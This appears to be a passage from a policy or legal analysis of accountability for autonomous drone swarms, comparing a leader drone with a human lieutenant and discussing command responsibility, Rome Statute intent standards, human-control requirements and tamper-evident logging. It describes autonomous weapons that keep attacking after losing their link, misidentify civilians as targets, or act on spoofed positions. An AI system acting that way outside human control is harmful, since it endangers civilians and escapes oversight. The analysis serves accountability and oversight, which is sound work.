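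Mission command only works with the right subordinates. According to Joint Base Langley-Eustis, the updated doctrine has seven principles, and competence, trust and shared understanding come before orders. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* explains that the revision also covers how to train subordinates for the role.

Four things make it lawful and workable to delegate an attack to a lieutenant, and a leader drone has trouble with all of them.

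| Condition | A lieutenant | A leader drone |
|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding | Knows why the commander wants the guns destroyed | Has a target list, an area and a time limit |
| Duty to refuse unlawful orders | Must refuse an order to attack a hospital | Applies only the prohibitions that someone has programmed |
| Ability to report | Can describe anything that seems wrong, and testify later | Can send data while the link works, but only about what its sensors and software detect |
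| Liability to punishment | Can go to prison | Cannot |

If the gun crews in the test case surrendered at minute 14, a lieutenant would understand that the shelling had stopped and that the law now protected the crews. The leader drone would keep assigning followers to the guns unless an engineer had programmed it to recognise a surrender.

A programmed prohibition is useful, and in one way more dependable than a lieutenant, because pressure from a superior can't make software ignore it. But a lieutenant who refuses an order has judged that particular order, while the prohibition was decided earlier by whoever wrote or configured the software, and someone with access to the settings can remove it. The lieutenant also has a personal reason to refuse, because under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), following orders is no excuse for a manifestly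 unlawful act.

The drone does best on reporting, because it can transmit constantly and has no career incentive to hide mistakes. It loses this advantage when the link fails at minute 12.

The clearest difference between a leader drone and a human lieutenant is that a military can try and punish the lieutenant. It can ground the drone or retrain its software, which may prevent another mistake, but that doesn't hold anyone responsible for the mistake already made. A lieutenant can also object to an order before carrying it out, which a leader drone can't do. When a commander delegates to a drone instead of a lieutenant, the people who remain therefore have to take on the lieutenant's duties as well as their own.

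### Control as what a responsible commander needs

In *Command Responsibility*, a 2021 article in the Journal of National Security Law and Policy, US Army lawyer Miller proposes that "meaningful human control" should mean "the control necessary to facilitate responsible command".

The reasoning starts from what commanders already do. They don't control each pull of a trigger. The law holds them responsible because they control the operation as a whole, by setting rules of engagement, limiting where and when their forces fight, training them, and investigating when something goes wrong. On this view, a weapon leaves its commander in control if its design lets the commander do that job. Miller derives three requirements:

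- The commander can understand what the weapon can and can't do, and explain this to the troops.
- The commander can limit at least the time and the area in which it operates.
- Investigators can find out why it did something unexpected.

More dangerous settings call for more control. Miller imagines an autonomous anti-tank weapon that mistakes other objects for tanks slightly more often than a person would. A commander might confine it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little civilian traffic, and put up roadblocks. Nearer the towns, the commander might also need to mark places it may not fire on. In the towns, a person might have to supervise it. If jamming could cut that person's link to the weapon, the commander must be able to instruct it in advance to stop attacking when the link is lost.

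The swarm in the test case meets Miller's requirement on time and area. Whether it meets the other two depends on what the commander knew about the software, including its lost-link behaviour, and on what the drones recorded. A swarm could meet all three and still strike gun 4 while a family is beside it, so the standard is less strict than the version of meaningful human control that requires a system to keep responding as people change their instructions. Miller's standard is also easier to apply, because testers and lawyers can check each requirement before the swarm flies.

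Miller is less convincing on accidents. If a satellite-guided bomb goes astray because of an unexpected fault, the commander has probably not broken the law, but must have the fault investigated before using that type of bomb again. Miller argues that an autonomous weapon's unintended action is also unforeseeable only the first time. A leader drone's first accident, though, could consist of eight strikes. The next accident might come from retrained software or a replacement leader with a different camera, and the commander could plausibly claim that it was unforeseeable too.

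### Can a drone commit a crime?

Command responsibility is also a doctrine of criminal law, under which commanders are liable if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' war crimes. Miller relies on it to hold commanders liable when they fail to restrain an autonomous weapon. The main objection is that the doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. Crimes require a mental state such as intent, and a drone has none that a court could recognise.

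In the SIPRI study *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) report that some scholars think a commander's relationship to an autonomous weapon resembles the relationship to human subordinates. Others reply that only people can commit chargeable offences. That reply seems right, and it fits the principle states accepted in Geneva in 2019 that accountability can't be transferred to machines.

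The answer matters a lot because command responsibility is unusually easy to prove. A military commander is liable under the Rome Statute for crimes that he or she "should have known" about, so negligence can be enough. But to be convicted of personally making an unlawful attack, a commander must have acted with intent or, under some rules, recklessly.

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako writes that the doctrine of command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it presupposes effective control over subordinates, but later calls it a key mechanism for holding commanders to account. The two claims are consistent only if a court can treat a defective weapon like a disobedient soldier.

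Command responsibility still applies where a person commits the crime. If the operator knowingly approves a school as a target, a commander who should have known and did nothing could be liable. But if the leader drone misidentifies the school as an ammunition store, no subordinate has committed a crime, so prosecutors have to look at what the commander personally did and knew.

The objection defeats part of Miller's argument. The duties of a responsible commander are still a sensible guide to how much control a weapon should allow. But those duties alone don't make a commander criminally liable for neglecting to control a machine, and a state that wants commanders to be liable for this would probably need to create a new offence.

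### What someone would have to prove

| Who | What they must have done | Knowledge or intent |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Broken an international obligation, through people whose conduct counts as its own | No general requirement; it depends on the obligation |
| A commander or operator, for a personal crime | Made an unlawful attack | Intent; recklessness is probably enough under Additional Protocol I but probably not under the Rome Statute |
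| A commander, for a subordinate's crime | Failed to prevent or punish it | Knew or should have known |
| A developer, for assisting a crime | Made a substantial contribution to it | Knowledge that the work would assist it; the Rome Statute also requires that purpose |

A state can be responsible even if no one in it has committed a crime. It is also responsible for omissions, such as failing to review a weapon or train its users. Mako thinks it is hard to attribute a system's unpredictable actions to a state. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that the state always stays responsible through the commander who authorises the weapon's use. The second view is more convincing for the swarm in the test case, because a soldier launched it. If any military ever fields machines that can rewrite their own rules of operation, the article would treat them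 much like organs of the state.

Showing that the state broke a rule is harder. Bo and colleagues quote the American position that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful harm even if a malfunction caused it. If a software fault leads the leader drone to destroy a civilian truck, the two governments could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the state acted unlawfully.

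**Commanders and operators.** Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully". The ICRC reads this as covering recklessness, which means seeing an unjustified risk and taking it anyway. The Rome Statute requires intent, which includes near-certainty, but many scholars conclude that it doesn't include recklessness. In the earlier example of a class order with 50 civilian trucks in the box, the software had a 64% chance of adding at least one truck to its targets. A commander who knew this was arguably reckless but not close to certain. With 500 trucks, the chance would exceed 99.99%, and the commander would find it very hard to deny intent.

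Carelessness alone is not a war crime under either treaty. An operator who approved the battery as a target using a ten-minute-old image when a newer one was available may have broken the duty to take precautions, but the war crimes provisions don't cover that duty. A military could still discipline the operator, and some countries' laws punish negligence in war. In the United States, ordinary laws on negligent deaths could apply.

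If the link were still working at minute 13 and the operator knew about the family but did nothing, the operator's legal responsibility would be unclear. Additional Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act. But the countries that negotiated the Rome Statute couldn't agree on a general rule about omissions, so they left it out.

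Approving strikes quickly raises a similar problem. Mako writes that Israeli operators in Gaza reportedly approved AI-generated targets in 20 seconds on average, with a 10% error rate. An operator who knows about such an error rate and approves targets without checking them properly is closer to being reckless than one who has good reason to trust the software. But automation bias can keep operators from noticing the risk, which makes even negligence hard to prove.

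The engineer who wrote the auction rule that ignores farmhouses has almost certainly committed no crime. Prosecutors would have to connect the work to a particular armed conflict, which is difficult if the engineer finished it years earlier, and show that it contributed substantially to a war crime. At the ICC they would also have to show that the engineer meant to help the crime happen. An engineer who updated the software during a war, knowing that the army would use it to hunt civilians, would face a much greater risk of conviction. Mako expects developers to argue that they couldn't have foreseen how a deep-learning system would fail in combat.

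A company's work counts as the state's conduct if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Bo and colleagues leave aside corporate liability under domestic law. That might be a more realistic way to obtain compensation, though Mako warns that courts may be unable to see classified military evidence.

Whether this leaves an "accountability gap" depends partly on what one expects of the law. McFarland (2020), in *Accountability*, rejects the idea that autonomy would create a gap that makes the law ineffective. That seems right when someone deliberately sends a swarm against civilians. It is less reassuring when several people in a chain were each slightly careless, because it's possible that none of them committed a crime.

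### Does a leader make responsibility easier to locate?

The SIPRI study, of which Vincent Boulanin is a co-author, gives four reasons why accountability is difficult with autonomous weapons:

1. States disagree about what the law requires of the people who use them.
2. Unpredictable software revives old disputes, such as whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.
3. Many people contribute to each attack, from programmers to commanders.
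4. Opaque software can make an incident harder to investigate, though digital logs might make it easier.

In a July 2026 Lieber Institute article, Burak Oktenli attributes a slightly different list to Boulanin, replacing the problem of investigating a system's behaviour with the problem of foreseeing it. Oktenli then treats most of the difficulty as a governance problem that better hardware can't solve. Engineers have more to do under the original list, because they determine what a swarm records.

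Oktenli's own contribution is to compare three ways in which a swarm can combine its drones' readings into one action.

In the first design, each drone attacks only when its own targeting threshold is met. Oktenli considers responsibility fairly easy to trace here because it follows a chain of individual confirmations, and says small Ukrainian drone teams worked in roughly this way early in the war. But people gave the confirmations in those teams, and if software decides that the threshold has been met, the chain consists of eight separate calculations without a human decision.

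In the second design, the attack succeeds if enough drones reach their targets, even if the others are lost. Responsibility then spreads across the group, because no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation was lawful.

In the third, one element leads and the rest follow. Analysts at the British defence institute RUSI have often described Russian long-range strike packages this way. Oktenli writes that having one leader makes responsibility "easy to locate in principle", but warns that a deceived leader passes its error to every follower.

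The test case supports only part of that claim. Suppose follower 3 destroys a civilian truck at minute 20. A leader makes it much easier for investigators to find the calculation that sent follower 3 to the truck, because they can look up one assignment instead of reconstructing as many as 64 bids, one for each pairing of drone and gun.

Having a leader drone hardly makes it easier to find the person responsible. The operator approved the battery as a target from an old image. The commander accepted that the swarm would keep attacking without a link. An engineer set the confidence threshold, and a testing official judged the recognition software good enough. If enemy fire destroyed the original leader at minute 14, someone also decided which drone could replace it. All of these people could also be responsible if the drones had assigned tasks by auction instead of following a leader.

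A leader drone can make the wrong person look responsible for a strike. Investigators may focus on whoever configured the leader, even when a procurement office had refused to pay for a cheap check on the followers that would have prevented the strike.

Oktenli is more persuasive on the question of whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the followers would do once committed. A military can settle that before launch by naming the person. *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023) argues that states should set out who is to do what, when and where. In the test case, the commander might sign for the lost-link behaviour, the operator for the target list and the age of the image, and the testing official for the error rate in the manual. If the manual warned that nobody had tested the software on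 guns under netting and the commander used it against them anyway, the warning would be evidence of what the commander knew.

### The records an investigator would need

For the destroyed truck, an investigator would want answers to at least five questions.

| Question | Useful records |
|---|---|
| What did the operator approve? | The order, the image and its age, and any confidence scores on the display |
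| Why did the leader treat the truck as a gun? | The camera image, the software version, the score and the threshold |
| Why did follower 3 attack it? | The leader's assignment and the messages that follower 3 received |
| Could anyone have stopped it? | When each link failed, when the dive began, and any cancellation, with the drones that confirmed it |
| Who chose the settings? | The name and time for each change to the threshold, the lost-link behaviour and the software |

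Oktenli would also record whether the sensors agreed and whether the software's classification kept changing before it settled, since this can change the investigator's verdict. If the leader classified the truck as a gun with 97% confidence for ten seconds, the fault probably lies in the software's training. If it alternated between "truck" and "gun" and attacked as soon as its confidence reached 81%, the investigator should ask who decided that 80% was enough to attack.

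Even complete records may not explain why the software wrongly identified an object as a gun. Boulanin and Bo suggest that states could prohibit autonomous weapons whose design prevents anyone from tracing the cause of an incident, possibly including those with unexplainable machine learning. They also say that current machine learning for target recognition is unexplainable, so including it would make the ban very broad. Without a full explanation, investigators can still learn a good deal by running the saved image through the same version of the software. If the software repeats the mistake, and similar images were available during testing, someone could have foreseen the problem.

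The log must also be hard to falsify. One common method is to add a code to each entry, calculated from the entry before it, so that if someone later changes an entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one. This can show that nobody altered the record after the flight, but not that the sensors were right.

In the earlier example, an enemy's false satellite signal makes the leader place every target 200 metres too far east. Suppose follower 5, whose own navigation is accurate, flies to the coordinates it receives for gun 5 and hits a farmhouse. The log shows a real gun, high confidence, a position inside the box and an impact within two metres of the assigned point. The entries are all authentic, and they agree with each other because each later step relied on the same false position.

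Oktenli worries that an enemy could gradually distort a swarm's picture of its surroundings over weeks. The answer is to protect and check both the data going into the swarm and the log coming out.

After the attack, investigators need evidence from outside the swarm, such as satellite images, the crater or testimony from the people who lived in the farmhouse. Bo and colleagues report that critics accuse militaries of favouring their own sources over civilian ones, and that external investigators usually depend on what states will share. Britain has argued that the automatic records of autonomous weapons could improve accountability. They could, but a detailed log may also make investigators less willing to believe a farmer who says the gun was 200 metres away.
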